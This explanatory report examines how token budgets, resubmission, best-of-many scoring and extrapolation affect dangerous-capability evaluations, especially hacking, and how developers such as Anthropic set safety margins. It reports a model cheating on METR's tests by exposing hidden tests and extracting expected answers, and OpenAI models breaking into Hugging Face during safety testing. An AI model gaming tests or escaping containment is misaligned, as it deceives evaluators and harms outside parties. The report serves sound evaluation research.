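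The method is also hard to apply to hacking, where no single sentence counts as success. A tester would have to run whole attacks, and at $10 a run, observing a one-in-10,000 success even once would cost about $100,000 for a single task. Angell and colleagues make rare events cheaper to measure when the output is text. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from this unsafe version, and weight each harmful answer by how much likelier or less likely the original model was to write it:

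estimated risk = (1/k) × Σᵢ [P_original(xᵢ) / P_unsafe(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the i-th of k answers, and h is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. The estimates matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, so 500 samples could measure a probability of about one in 10,000. But the tester needs access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators of closed models seldom have. The method would probably also be harder to use on long agent runs, because the ratio is a product over every token and small differences build up.

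### Letting a model submit again

A user can also ask the model to reconsider within a single run. In a June 2026 study, McFadyen and colleagues let the model submit up to 999 answers per run, and after each one the software prompted it to refine its answer or try something different. In half the runs, the prompt also included whether the answer was right. The table shows how many points a benchmark score rose when they counted a correct answer anywhere in the run instead of only the first answer.

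| Benchmark | Average gain | Told if right | Not told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 17.3 | 25.2 | 9.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 14.4 | 16.0 | 12.7 |
| HealthBench | 14.2 | 15.7 | 12.7 |
| TerminalBench | 10.4 | 12.4 | 8.4 |
| FrontierMath | 6.4 | 7.5 | 5.3 |

These gains are separate from the budget gains in the same study, which are measured by comparing long runs with short ones. HealthBench scores barely rose with a larger budget but rose 14 points with resubmission, mostly within the first three answers.

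Feedback made a statistically clear difference only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On Humanity's Last Exam, models kept finding new answers for longer and needed 12 or 13 submissions to get 90% of the gain. A model told that its answer is wrong may keep searching when it might otherwise stop. McFadyen and colleagues had removed the multiple-choice questions because feedback would let a model find the right option by elimination. On TerminalBench, models reached 90% of the gain in 5 submissions with feedback and 14 without.

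### One long attempt or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues also asked how a user with a fixed number of tokens should use them. They compared one run that used the whole budget with ten runs that each had a tenth of it, and counted a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Total tokens at which ten short runs pull ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
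| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |

The percentages are for the full token cap on each benchmark. Short runs easily outperform a long run on question-and-answer benchmarks, where the model loses little by starting over. In software and mathematics, the model has to build its answer step by step, and a short run may end before it makes useful progress. On those benchmarks, ten short runs overtook one long run only near the cap.

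Newer models gained less from splitting the budget on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one, although that benchmark had only 12 problems. The comparison did not include hacking. In AISI's tests, no model finished The Last Ones, the simulated network attack, with fewer than 30 million tokens. This suggests that splitting a budget of 100 million tokens into ten runs would have hidden every complete attack. Testers looking for the most a model can do should therefore try both one long run and many short ones, though an attacker with enough money could make many full-length runs.

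### When counting any success overstates the risk

Best-of-many scoring counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. The score describes what a person could achieve only if that person can tell which attempt succeeded, and a misuser may not have the answer key that the tester uses to do this.

In runs without feedback, McFadyen and colleagues found that scores dropped when they counted only a model's first or last answer. The drop was largest on HealthBench, because models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. McFadyen and colleagues report no drop on SWE-Bench Pro, where models that found a correct fix kept it. That can be true only of the last answer, since resubmitting without feedback added 12.7 points to the first-answer score. In a small pilot, a language model that picked the best of several answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks, and a misuser could do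 the same. The first-answer score therefore understates what an attacker with a second model could do.

Errors in the tester's checks also add up over repeated attempts. If a checker accepts a wrong answer with probability f, then n wrong answers produce at least one false success with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. McFadyen and colleagues looked for such errors on Humanity's Last Exam by having two stronger models re-grade a sample. Their checker had accepted one wrong answer in 2,186, which would add at most about 0.5 points over ten attempts and 5 over a hundred. The 19-point gain from ten short runs is far larger than the 0.5 points these errors could explain.

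The 28-point gain on HealthBench is more doubtful. Among answers whose quality the two stronger models agreed on, the checker scored 17% much too high and 18% much too low. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out on average. But taking the best of ten scores keeps the errors that are too high and discards the ones that are too low, so some of the gain is probably noise.

The choice of checker can greatly change the result. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a model answered each of 50 harmful requests 100 times. One automatic checker looked only for refusal phrases and found at least one success for every request, partly because it accepted incoherent text. Two other checkers found successes for 80% and 50% of requests, and inspection by hand found them for about 42%. Angell and colleagues' figures also rely on an automatic checker. If it wrongly flagged one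 in 10,000 harmless answers, it would mistakenly find a harmful answer to 63% of requests. The same checker gave a result of 18% for Olmo-3-7B, which suggests that the checker's error rate was much lower.

How much a misuser gains from repeated attempts also depends on how well they can check the answers. Suppose someone keeps asking until an answer passes a test that accepts every right answer and a fraction f of the wrong ones. That answer is right with probability p / (p + (1 − p) × f), where p is the chance that a single attempt is right. If the model is right 2% of the time and the test accepts one wrong answer in a hundred, the accepted answer has a 67% chance of being right. If the test accepts one wrong answer in ten, the chance is 17%, and with no test it is 2%.

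The case for best-of-many scoring is clearest in hacking, where an attacker can usually tell what worked. McFadyen and colleagues consider feedback about correctness most realistic where something outside the model can verify the result, such as running code or a formal proof, and less realistic for open-ended expert reasoning. Best-of-100 scoring would badly overstate how much the model helps someone who has to try 100 laboratory protocols to learn which works. It also overstates the danger from an attacker who gets only a few tries, even if every success is obvious.

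The calculation also changes when many people try to misuse a model separately. If 1,000 people each acted on a single answer with a 0.5% chance of being right, at least one of them would almost certainly have a working answer, even if nobody could recognise it in advance. One person who had 1,000 such answers, could not tell which were right and acted on one would still have only a 0.5% chance. To assess this kind of threat, testers need the success rate of a single answer and an estimate of how many people would try.

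If a model fails every task under best-of-many scoring, with perfect feedback and as many attempts as an attacker could make, the result gives strong reassurance for the tasks tested. A success under the same rules is harder to interpret, so it has to be reported with the per-attempt success rate. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends reporting both the best-of-many result and the per-attempt rate, and fixing the number of attempts before the test so that nobody can choose a convenient number after seeing the results.

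## Estimating performance beyond the tested budget

When a capability curve is still rising at the token cap, testers know that the model would do better with more tokens, but not how much better. To estimate that, they have to project the curve past the last measured point.

### Extending the line

The steady gain per doubling of the budget in AISI's March hacking tests suggests the simplest way to do this. If a model scores S₀ at budget B₀ and gains d points per doubling, its projected score at a larger budget B is

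S(B) = S₀ + d × log₂(B/B₀)

Suppose a hypothetical model succeeds in 20% of its runs at 1.25 million tokens and 24% at 2.5 million, so d, the gain per doubling, is 4 percentage points. Increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens is a 20-fold increase, or about 4.3 doublings. The success rate projected by the line is therefore 24 + 4 × 4.3, or about 41%. If the developer's threshold were 30%, the projected score would exceed it even though the measured score did not.

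The line can't hold at every budget, because it would put the success rate above 100% beyond about 1.3 trillion tokens and below zero under about 39,000. A real curve starts flat, rises, and flattens again, so a straight line can fit only the middle. If the model can't do some of the tasks at any budget, the curve will flatten well short of 100%.

The measured points don't show how soon the bend will come. Each of these assumptions fits the invented model's two scores exactly:

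| Assumption | Projected score at 50 million tokens |
|---|---|
| Each doubling adds a fifth less than the one before | 34% |
| Each doubling adds 4 points | 41% |
| Each doubling multiplies the score by 1.2 | 53% |

The last row is a power law. In a July note on measuring agents, METR (2026) lists both this and the logarithmic line as common patterns, but adds that there may be no consistent relationship.

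Chance makes the projection even less certain. With 71 tasks and five runs of each, a gain of 4 points is only 14 more successful runs out of 355. Random variation in that count gives a 95% range of about 2 to 6 points per doubling, which puts the straight-line projection anywhere from 33% to 50%. The real range is wider, because runs on the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Fitting a line to the whole curve instead of the last doubling would narrow the range, but only if the whole curve is straight.

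People who predict the training of large models from small ones have the same problem. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) found that such predictions held up across a tenfold increase in scale. Further out, estimates from separate samples of 128 training runs diverged, even though they had agreed near the data. The least accurate estimates were of the level at which the curve flattens, which are unreliable until the flattening has begun. Going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens is a twentyfold increase, larger than the tenfold range over which those predictions held up.

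*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It rated their solutions with Elo scores, the chess rating system in which a 400-point lead means ten wins for every loss. Making ten times as many independent attempts and keeping the best gains exactly 400 points, because the best attempt overall is ten times as likely to be in the larger batch. Every system kept improving up to 100 million tokens, but the gain per tenfold increase in budget peaked and then shrank. A line fitted around the peak would therefore overestimate performance at larger budgets.

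More budget can make results worse. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) tested agents on estimating redshift, an astronomy problem, with different amounts of background information. The score was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for predictions worse than always guessing the average. With no extra information, a longer budget lowered the score from −0.43 to −0.71, probably because the agents continued further with a wrong approach. When the agents had a description of the interface, a longer budget raised the score from −0.61 to −0.38. With the full protocol, every run already matched the reference answer, so budget made no difference. A tester whose agent lacks some fact about its target might therefore see flat or falling scores and extrapolate from them, while an attacker who has that fact would see scores rise with budget.

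### Longer tasks need more tokens

In July 2026 AISI offered a reason why curves keep rising. It took 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own hacking challenges, and found the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to solve each one. That number rose with the time a skilled person would take, according to a power law:

tokens needed = c × (human time)^α

Here c is a constant and α is between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens if α is 1, and about 1.6 times as many if α is 0.7. Each increase in the budget therefore makes longer tasks feasible.

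A fixed token cap cuts off the longest tasks first, while short ones still get a full attempt. The Last Ones takes an expert 20 hours and took models at least 30 million tokens. If the tokens a task needs grow in proportion to expert time raised to the power α, a cap of 2.5 million tokens would run out on tasks that take an expert about 1.7 hours for α = 1, or about 35 minutes for α = 0.7. A model that failed a ten-hour task under that cap might have been able to do it with more tokens.

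Some tasks depart a long way from this pattern. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that Mythos Preview solved all six of the hacking tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. It solved them on every attempt, under a cap of only 2.5 million tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time under the same cap, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed it. The result on the sixth task fits the power law, but the other five suggest that a tester who relied on the law would badly overestimate the tokens a strong model needs.

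AISI's illustration is also hard to reconcile with its exponent. AISI says an agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week of work. A 40-hour week is 2,400 times as long as a minute, so even with α at 1, a billion tokens for the week would imply more than 400,000 for the minute, not thousands. AISI has promised a fuller analysis. Until then, the law is more useful for ranking tasks by the budget they need than for setting the budget.

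Outside these two sets of tasks, human time is a weaker guide to token use. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found a rank correlation of only 0.32 between agents' token use and experts' time estimates on SWE-bench Verified, a set of fixes to real software. About 7% of the tasks that experts put at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task of over an hour. Most tasks in SWE-bench Verified are short, though, and a relationship that spans minutes to days can be hard to see within a narrow range.

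On ordinary computer work such as editing and browsing, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) found that agents took more steps on tasks that took people longer. But agents struggled with 44% of the tasks that people found easy. For example, they might fail to close a moving pop-up window because they see only occasional snapshots of the screen. More tokens wouldn't fix that. The paper concludes that time-horizon trends from software carry over only partly to this kind of work.

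### Time horizons at two budgets

The token budget has a large effect on AISI's estimates of the time horizon for hacking at an 80% success rate. At the frontier, the estimate is about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. For one recent model, it rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

Raising the token budget twentyfold made the horizon six or seven times longer. The power law alone would predict at least a twentyfold increase, so running out of tokens can't be the only thing that stopped these models. Part of the difference is that the law describes the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens on each task, while the horizon requires success four times in five. A model may sometimes finish a 30-hour task within 50 million tokens and still be far from doing so reliably.

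The 14-hour figure is also uncertain. In May the longest task in AISI's hacking suite took 12 hours, so unless AISI has since added longer ones, 14 hours is longer than any task it tested. AISI wrote then that without the 2.5-million cap, success rates were so high that it could not calculate horizons. The July estimates use a penalised fit, a statistical method that keeps the fitted curve from taking an extreme shape when the data barely constrain it. This makes an estimate possible, but the result depends partly on the penalty. Experts had also timed only about a third of the tasks in the suite, and AISI used estimates for the rest.

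The effect on the trend may matter more to a government trying to plan ahead. AISI had estimated, using a budget of 2.5 million tokens, that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024. For models released over the past year, it found a trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the doubling time at 2.5 million tokens were still 4.7 months, it would be about 2.9 months at 50 million, and the horizon would grow about seventeenfold in a year instead of sixfold.

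AISI keeps the cap small so that it can compare new models with old ones and still see differences between them. That is reasonable for tracking progress, but AISI says that the cap understates what models can do, so results under it are a poor basis for deciding whether a particular model is safe to release.

### MirrorCode and runs of a billion tokens

The largest budgets with published results are for software tasks. In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark Epoch AI built with METR, a model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The new program must produce exactly the same output, including on tests the model never sees. The 25 target programs range from small Unix utilities to interpreters and bioinformatics tools.

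Most attempts in the original study had a budget of 1 billion tokens, with a different limit for the largest programs. The public leaderboard now allows 10 billion tokens and seven days. One run on a large task cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days without human help. Epoch notes that many software benchmarks limit spending to $1 to $10 per task, even for work that would take a person weeks.

Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. The rebuilt program failed one of 2,001 tests. Epoch believes the same work would take an engineer without AI between 2 and 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week, the model cost between 37 cents and $3 for each hour of human work replaced.

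Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons inference costs can rise. Models may take on bigger jobs, or they may spend more relative to what a person would charge for the same job. An attacker will accept the first kind of increase much more readily than the second. Even a 19-day run may be far cheaper than hiring someone to do the work.

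Budget doesn't explain everything on MirrorCode, either. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), Epoch and METR think the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. The best score in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) was 56%. A tester projecting the older models' curves to larger budgets would have needed to know whether those models could ever build the harder programs, and a curve based on easier successes doesn't show that.

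The tasks also suit long runs unusually well, since the model can keep comparing its output with a known target. Because the programs are open source, models may have seen the original code in training. Epoch screened for memorisation and found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on some they did. This suggests that memorisation was not the main cause of success, though it may have contributed.

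### Where extra tokens added little

In METR's own software tests, raising budgets to 32 million tokens added little to the performance of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which suggests that their performance had leveled off. METR's time horizon estimates depend on this being right, because Kwa and colleagues chose token limits that they believed were high enough for success rates to level off.

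METR has since become less sure that scores plateau. Its July note points out that a score taken at the plateau is undefined if the curve never reaches one. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a blog post by METR staff, joelbkr recalls that the team expected scores on RE-Bench, its set of machine-learning engineering tasks, to stop rising soon as models such as o1-preview made more attempts. When the team collected more data, the curve did not flatten. The post says it is "currently unclear to us at METR what the limits of token scaling are".

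Neither document withdraws the earlier measurements, and both findings can be true. The RE-Bench line uses the best of several separate attempts, which works because the agent can see its score as it goes. The same post says that performance within a single attempt typically levels off. METR's tests of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gave more tokens to single attempts at software tasks. So METR has revised its general view of how much a model can gain from more tokens, but not its finding about long single attempts on its own tasks.

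The post also argues that other benchmarks understate what models can do because agents put in too little effort. On PostTrainBench, where agents have ten hours to improve a small language model by further training, some stopped after two to four hours, although longer runs tended to score higher. That correlation doesn't show that making agents continue would help. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) reports mixed results on similar work. An agent that used 1.8 to 9.2 times as many tokens as the baseline improved clearly on the easier benchmarks, using 0.9 to 3.7 million tokens per point gained. On the hardest, a set of competition mathematics problems, about 14 million extra tokens yielded one more correct answer, which could have been chance. The agents had used the tokens to refine their initial approach when the task needed a different one.

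Some hacking results look flat too. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a joint testing exercise, ran two models on Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, with budgets of 2.5 million and 5 million tokens. For one model, the larger budget made almost no difference, even though its runs often hit the limit. That result is weak evidence about performance at larger budgets, such as 50 million tokens, because AISI's late successes came above 10 million.

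*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten leading models as general-purpose agents and found that their performance plateaued in longer runs. It excluded methods that compress an agent's history, so the plateau may be partly due to the context window filling up. Running several attempts in parallel helped less than it could have, because the models were poor at recognising which of their answers was right.

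### Successes that come from cheating

High test scores can also mislead. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in the same kind of agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer.

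METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure is probably too harsh, since a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Discarding those runs leaves no data for several of the longest tasks, which determine a long horizon. METR instead used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the general trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

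Cheating is a particular problem for projections because they depend heavily on late successes, and a longer run gives a model more chances to find a flaw in the test. In the invented example, 14 runs succeeded during the last doubling. If the model had cheated in four of them, removing those four would lower the projected score at 50 million tokens from 41% to 35%.

In tests of hacking ability, it isn't clear that cheating should count as failure. Breaking into the scoring software doesn't show that a model can do the assigned task, but it is a kind of hacking. Testers could report the break-in separately, as evidence about a different attack.

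### Using an expensive run as a preview

In late 2024, some people drew the hopeful conclusion from o1 that if extra inference compute can substitute for extra training, a developer can find out what its next model will do by running its current one at 100 times the usual budget. If the current model can't design a weapon with that much compute, the next one shouldn't be able to at the normal budget. Dangerous abilities would then appear early and at high cost in a model the developer had already studied, rather than several at once in an unfamiliar one.

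The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference compute (1.4 orders of magnitude) to perform as well. By that estimate, running a model at 100 times its usual inference budget would preview the performance of a model trained with about 27 times the compute.

The exchange stops working once the older model's curve flattens, and MIRI found plateaus in every period it studied. It also found that models trained with more compute gain more from each token on harder, longer tasks, where a preview would be most useful.

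McFadyen and colleagues tested whether newer models solve new tasks or solve the same tasks with fewer tokens. They counted a task as "unlocked" if a model solved it in at least two of five attempts. Newer models unlocked more tasks on all six benchmarks, with the largest gains in advanced mathematics and hacking. They used fewer tokens for already unlocked tasks on only four of the six. An older model with a huge token budget would be a good preview of newer models if progress came mostly from efficiency, but it may fail at any budget where progress comes mostly from new abilities.

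Cooling Tower is AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system. In tests with budgets of up to 100 million tokens, no model completed it until 2026, when a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts. Earlier tests gave some warning, because models got further into the attack with larger budgets. But the step from partial progress to a finished attack came with a later version of the same model, and AISI notes that such jumps can happen without a new release.

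Expensive runs are a better preview of what the same model will do when it becomes cheaper. If prices fall tenfold a year, a run at 100 times an ordinary user's budget shows what the model could do for that user in two years at the same budget. This version of the argument requires someone to run the expensive test, but it doesn't require an estimate of how much inference compute can substitute for training compute.

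A test of AISI's 71 hacking tasks that costs $3,550 at the March budget might cost $355,000 at 100 times that budget. A large developer could pay that, but few outside testers could, and a 19-day run would use up most of a short access period. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that computing costs were soaring and that some testers were getting far less time with models before release. AISI has released optstop, a tool that ends a test once its estimates are precise or stable enough, leaving more compute for the uncertain cases. That would save money on tasks a model nearly always passes or fails, but not on a task it might solve only after a billion tokens.

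A preview run can also do harm itself. During safety testing in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The argument assumes that developers can contain the present model while pushing it to its limits. Containment gets harder as the model gets better at hacking.

### Forecasting from cheaper runs

If nobody can afford the full test, evaluators can only forecast its result. AISI called for forecasting methods in March and said in July that it was developing them, but it still listed as an open question whether cheaper runs can predict performance at high budgets. The methods published so far in 2026 solve easier problems than this.

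*Test-Time Personalization* (2026) gives a formula for best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and a scoring model picks one. The formula uses measurements of how well the scoring model distinguishes good answers from bad ones to predict how quality improves as N grows. Across 15 combinations of task and scoring model, its average error was 2.9% for N up to 30. That error is small, but the tasks involved writing text to suit a particular user, and one of the formula's constants comes from a curve measured on the same kind of task. The formula cannot represent an agent that finds a new approach after 20 million tokens.

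Agents can also forecast their own needs partway through a run, which could help a tester decide whether an unfinished run was close to success. *BAGEN* (2026) asked them to give a range for the budget they still required. On a search task, the range contained the true figure 36.5% of the time for Claude Sonnet and 23.1% for Claude Opus, although Opus completed more of the tasks. Such forecasts can still be informative. In a simulated warehouse, agents usually predicted how much space they would use more accurately than a linear extrapolation from their use so far.

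Tests that record partial progress give a forecaster more information than tests that record only whether the model succeeded. On The Last Ones, for example, a forecaster can see that a run stopped at step 20 of 32. Similarly, according to METR's note, testers can estimate time horizons much more efficiently from a continuous score than from passes and failures. However, the steps in The Last Ones may not be equally hard, and a model that reaches step 20 may be stuck at step 21 whatever its budget.

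AISI already has the data for a fair trial of any forecasting method. For models it ran to 50 million tokens, it could fit a curve to only the first 2.5 million and compare the projection with the actual results. The trial would also need some separate short runs, because the start of a long run may not match a run capped at that point. It would need to include models newer than those used to design the method, since their curves may bend at larger budgets. A release decision depends on how often and by how much the forecasts are too low, as well as on the average error across models.

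## Setting a safety margin before release

No method can yet predict how much a model will gain from inference budgets larger than those tested, so the developer has to keep a safety margin between the model's measured ability and the capability threshold. The developer can then justify release without assuming that nobody will try harder than the testers did. It has to show only that nobody will raise the model's ability by more than the margin before the developer tests again and, if necessary, adds safeguards.

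### From a measurement to a decision

A developer adds safeguards once a model's measured ability reaches an alert line, which is set below the threshold by an allowance for error. The allowance has to cover any ability the testers failed to draw out of the model. It also has to cover gains from better scaffolds, cheaper tokens and larger budgets, both before the next test and while safeguards are being installed after a bad result. A developer that has published a model's weights can't add safeguards afterwards, so its allowance has to cover every improvement anyone ever makes to that model.

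Nobody knows U exactly, so the margin depends on how uncertain the developer is and how much risk it accepts. In a hypothetical example, the threshold is a hacking time horizon of 10 hours. The developer expects outsiders to double the model's horizon before the next test, and its uncertainty follows a bell curve measured in doublings.

| Uncertainty (one standard deviation) | Accepted chance of crossing the threshold | Alert line |
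|---|---|---|
| None | None | 5 hours |
| One doubling | 20% | 2.8 hours |
| Half a doubling | 2% | 2.5 hours |
| One doubling | 2% | 1.2 hours |

The accepted chance of danger depends on how much worse it is to release a dangerous model without safeguards than to put safeguards on a harmless one. If it is 50 times as bad, safeguards are worth adding once the chance of danger passes about 2%. If it is only four times as bad, the threshold is 20%. At the 2% level, halving the uncertainty moves the alert line from 1.2 hours to 2.5, so a developer with better tests can release a more capable model at the same risk. This gives companies a commercial reason to pay for good elicitation.

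### Compute, months and alert levels

Developers have mostly written their margins in one of three forms, and they often combine them.

| Form | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A multiple of effective compute | The warning tests go off while the model is still, say, six times short of the effective compute at which it would be dangerous | The distance is hard to measure |
| An allowance of time | The developer assumes that some months of better prompts, tools and fine-tuning are still to come | Progress per month varies |
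| An alert level | Reaching a lower score, or doing an easier task, triggers action | The gap between the alert level and the threshold may be a guess |

Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. A model has six times the effective compute of another if it performs as well as the other would after training with six times the computation. This measure resembles the compute-equivalent gain that Davidson and colleagues used for post-training enhancements, so a developer could in principle combine gains from training and tools in the same unit.

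### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic (2023) set a buffer of 6x effective compute in the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's plan for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. The plan defined a series of rising AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic placed its models of the time at ASL-2 and promised to pause training if a model approached ASL-3 before the matching protections were ready.

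A model can pass a dangerous capability level between tests during training. To limit this risk, Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It aimed to design warning tests that would trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute of the level it was worried about. This buffer was larger than the testing interval so that training could continue while the tests ran.

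Growth in training could use up most of this sixfold buffer. Suppose a model scored just under the warning line at one test and had four times the effective compute by the next. Only 6/4, or 1.5x, of the buffer would then remain to cover anything the testers missed. Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed were worth more than a 5x increase in training compute.

That comparison is somewhat harsh. A finished model is no longer growing through training, so the whole 6x is available to absorb later improvements. Anthropic also defined ASL-3 to include anything a model could do after extra work costing less than 1% as much as its training, which would cover a lot of fine-tuning. It did not say whether the computation used to run the model counted towards that 1%.

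Anthropic wrote the policy a year before o1. By MIRI's estimate of how training compute trades off against inference compute, the full buffer of 6x effective compute is roughly equivalent to increasing the inference budget about 12-fold, while 1.5x is equivalent to less than doubling it. Even the full buffer would have covered only the low end of the 10- to 50-fold budget increases that AISI later found recent models could use well.

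The margin also gave Anthropic time to correct a mistake. If a released model turned out to be able to pass the warning tests, Anthropic would stop selling it to new customers and check existing uses for serious danger. It expected that the margin would usually make withdrawing the model unnecessary. If a model instead passed a warning test while it was still more than 6x away from danger, the company could write harder tests, but it had to update the published policy before it resumed training.

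### The buffer in use

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported several shortfalls on its policy updates page (Anthropic, 2026). Staff finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques such as best-of-N sampling and chain-of-thought prompting. In one domain, the tests were not explicitly designed to establish the 6x buffer. Anthropic had no technique that could predict a buffer with confidence, so it relied on observation and rough predictions.

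The company judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low. A member of its Alignment Stress-Testing team, who had worked on the policy, corrected this in a forum discussion, writing that there had been significant under-elicitation. The employee added that the models were so far from the thresholds that they were unlikely to have crossed them even with better elicitation.

This is about the best published evidence for safety margins, because the margin was large enough to cover a real testing error. The evidence is a little circular, though, since the staff judged the distance to the threshold partly from the same tests that had understated the models' capabilities. In one domain, nobody had measured the distance.

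When Anthropic tested Claude 3 Opus in 2024, its teams informally guessed how likely the model would be to pass the warning lines for dangerous capabilities after three more months of elicitation work and no further pre-training. They gave it a 30% chance of passing the line for autonomy, a 30% chance of passing at least one line for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a 5% chance of passing the line for cyberattacks. Together, these guesses imply a 30% to 65% chance of passing at least one line, depending on how much the outcomes overlap.

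The warning lines were deliberately set below the thresholds, so a model that crosses one is not necessarily dangerous. One employee who contributed to the forecasts warned against placing much confidence in them, because nobody knew yet what the next round of tests would look like. The employee also opposed letting a forecast trigger a pause, since that would distort the forecasting. For example, a team that knows a 40% estimate will stop a training run has a reason to write 25% instead.

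### Version 2 and "surprising advances"

Anthropic dropped the 6x figure in October 2024, saying that fixed methods go out of date and that the science of testing was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. It also moved from testing every three months to every six, because the shorter interval had led teams to put frequency ahead of quality.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was the last version of this second policy. It used a short preliminary check to decide whether a model needed a full assessment, which was required if the model's effective compute in risky domains had risen at least fourfold since the last full assessment, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. Anthropic used calendar time for the second trigger because it had no better way to measure such improvements.

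In the full assessment, Anthropic had to judge whether the model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". "Widely accessible" meant techniques that a moderately resourced group could use without large custom infrastructure or confidential information. Anthropic left headroom in case someone stole the model or changed it through Anthropic's fine-tuning service in the months after the test. Staff also had to forecast informally how much elicitation would improve before the next round of testing.

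In principle, this standard handles inference scaling better than a compute multiple does. A larger token budget needs no special infrastructure or secret knowledge, so it falls within what Anthropic had to expect. Falling prices are also unsurprising. A tester applying the standard strictly in 2026 would have to assume that users will run hacking attempts of 50 million tokens, because AISI has published what such runs achieve. But the standard doesn't give a probability for "surprising", and two careful people could disagree about whether it means a one-in-five or a one-in-fifty event. In the invented example, that choice moved the alert line from 2.8 hours to 1.2.

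If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was far enough below a capability threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it. In May 2025 it applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 on this basis, without having established that the model had reached the threshold. If a model was just below a threshold, the official in charge of the policy could also require the next test before the usual fourfold growth.

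Version 2.2 also contained an alert level, under which Anthropic could rule out the thresholds for automated AI research with evidence that a model could not yet do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. The length of task a model can complete depends heavily on its token budget, as in AISI's estimates for hacking tasks, so the same model could fall at the bottom of that range or well above it.

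A reviewer at SaferAI, an organisation that rates companies' safety policies, argued that Anthropic had swapped definite commitments for vague ones and was asking the public to trust it. Others replied that the original policy had been less definite than it looked. For example, Anthropic had defined one ASL-3 threshold as 50% success on a set of autonomy tasks, but described the listed tasks as placeholders. Another participant found the six-month interval acceptable while models were far from dangerous, but thought that companies should later test the final version of each model before release. This participant held that view even though such testing would delay releases and tempt companies to rush the tests.

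In February 2026 the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it wanted.

### Versions 3.0 to 3.4

Later that month Anthropic replaced the structure with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which doesn't define future safety levels in advance. For each capability threshold, the policy gives a recommendation for the whole industry and, separately, Anthropic's own plans. The industry recommendation is usually that a developer should make a strong argument that its models won't cause a catastrophe. Anthropic still uses the ASL labels, but only for protections already in place.

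Anthropic gave two reasons. The first was that if one careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace, so Anthropic would no longer promise to meet the industry standard alone. The second was that it couldn't say far in advance which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold. It acknowledged the drawback that companies may differ greatly in what they consider a good argument for safety.

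Anthropic's main instrument is now the Risk Report, which it promises to publish every three to six months. Each report describes what the company's models can do, which safeguards are in place, how much risk remains, and why the benefits justify it.

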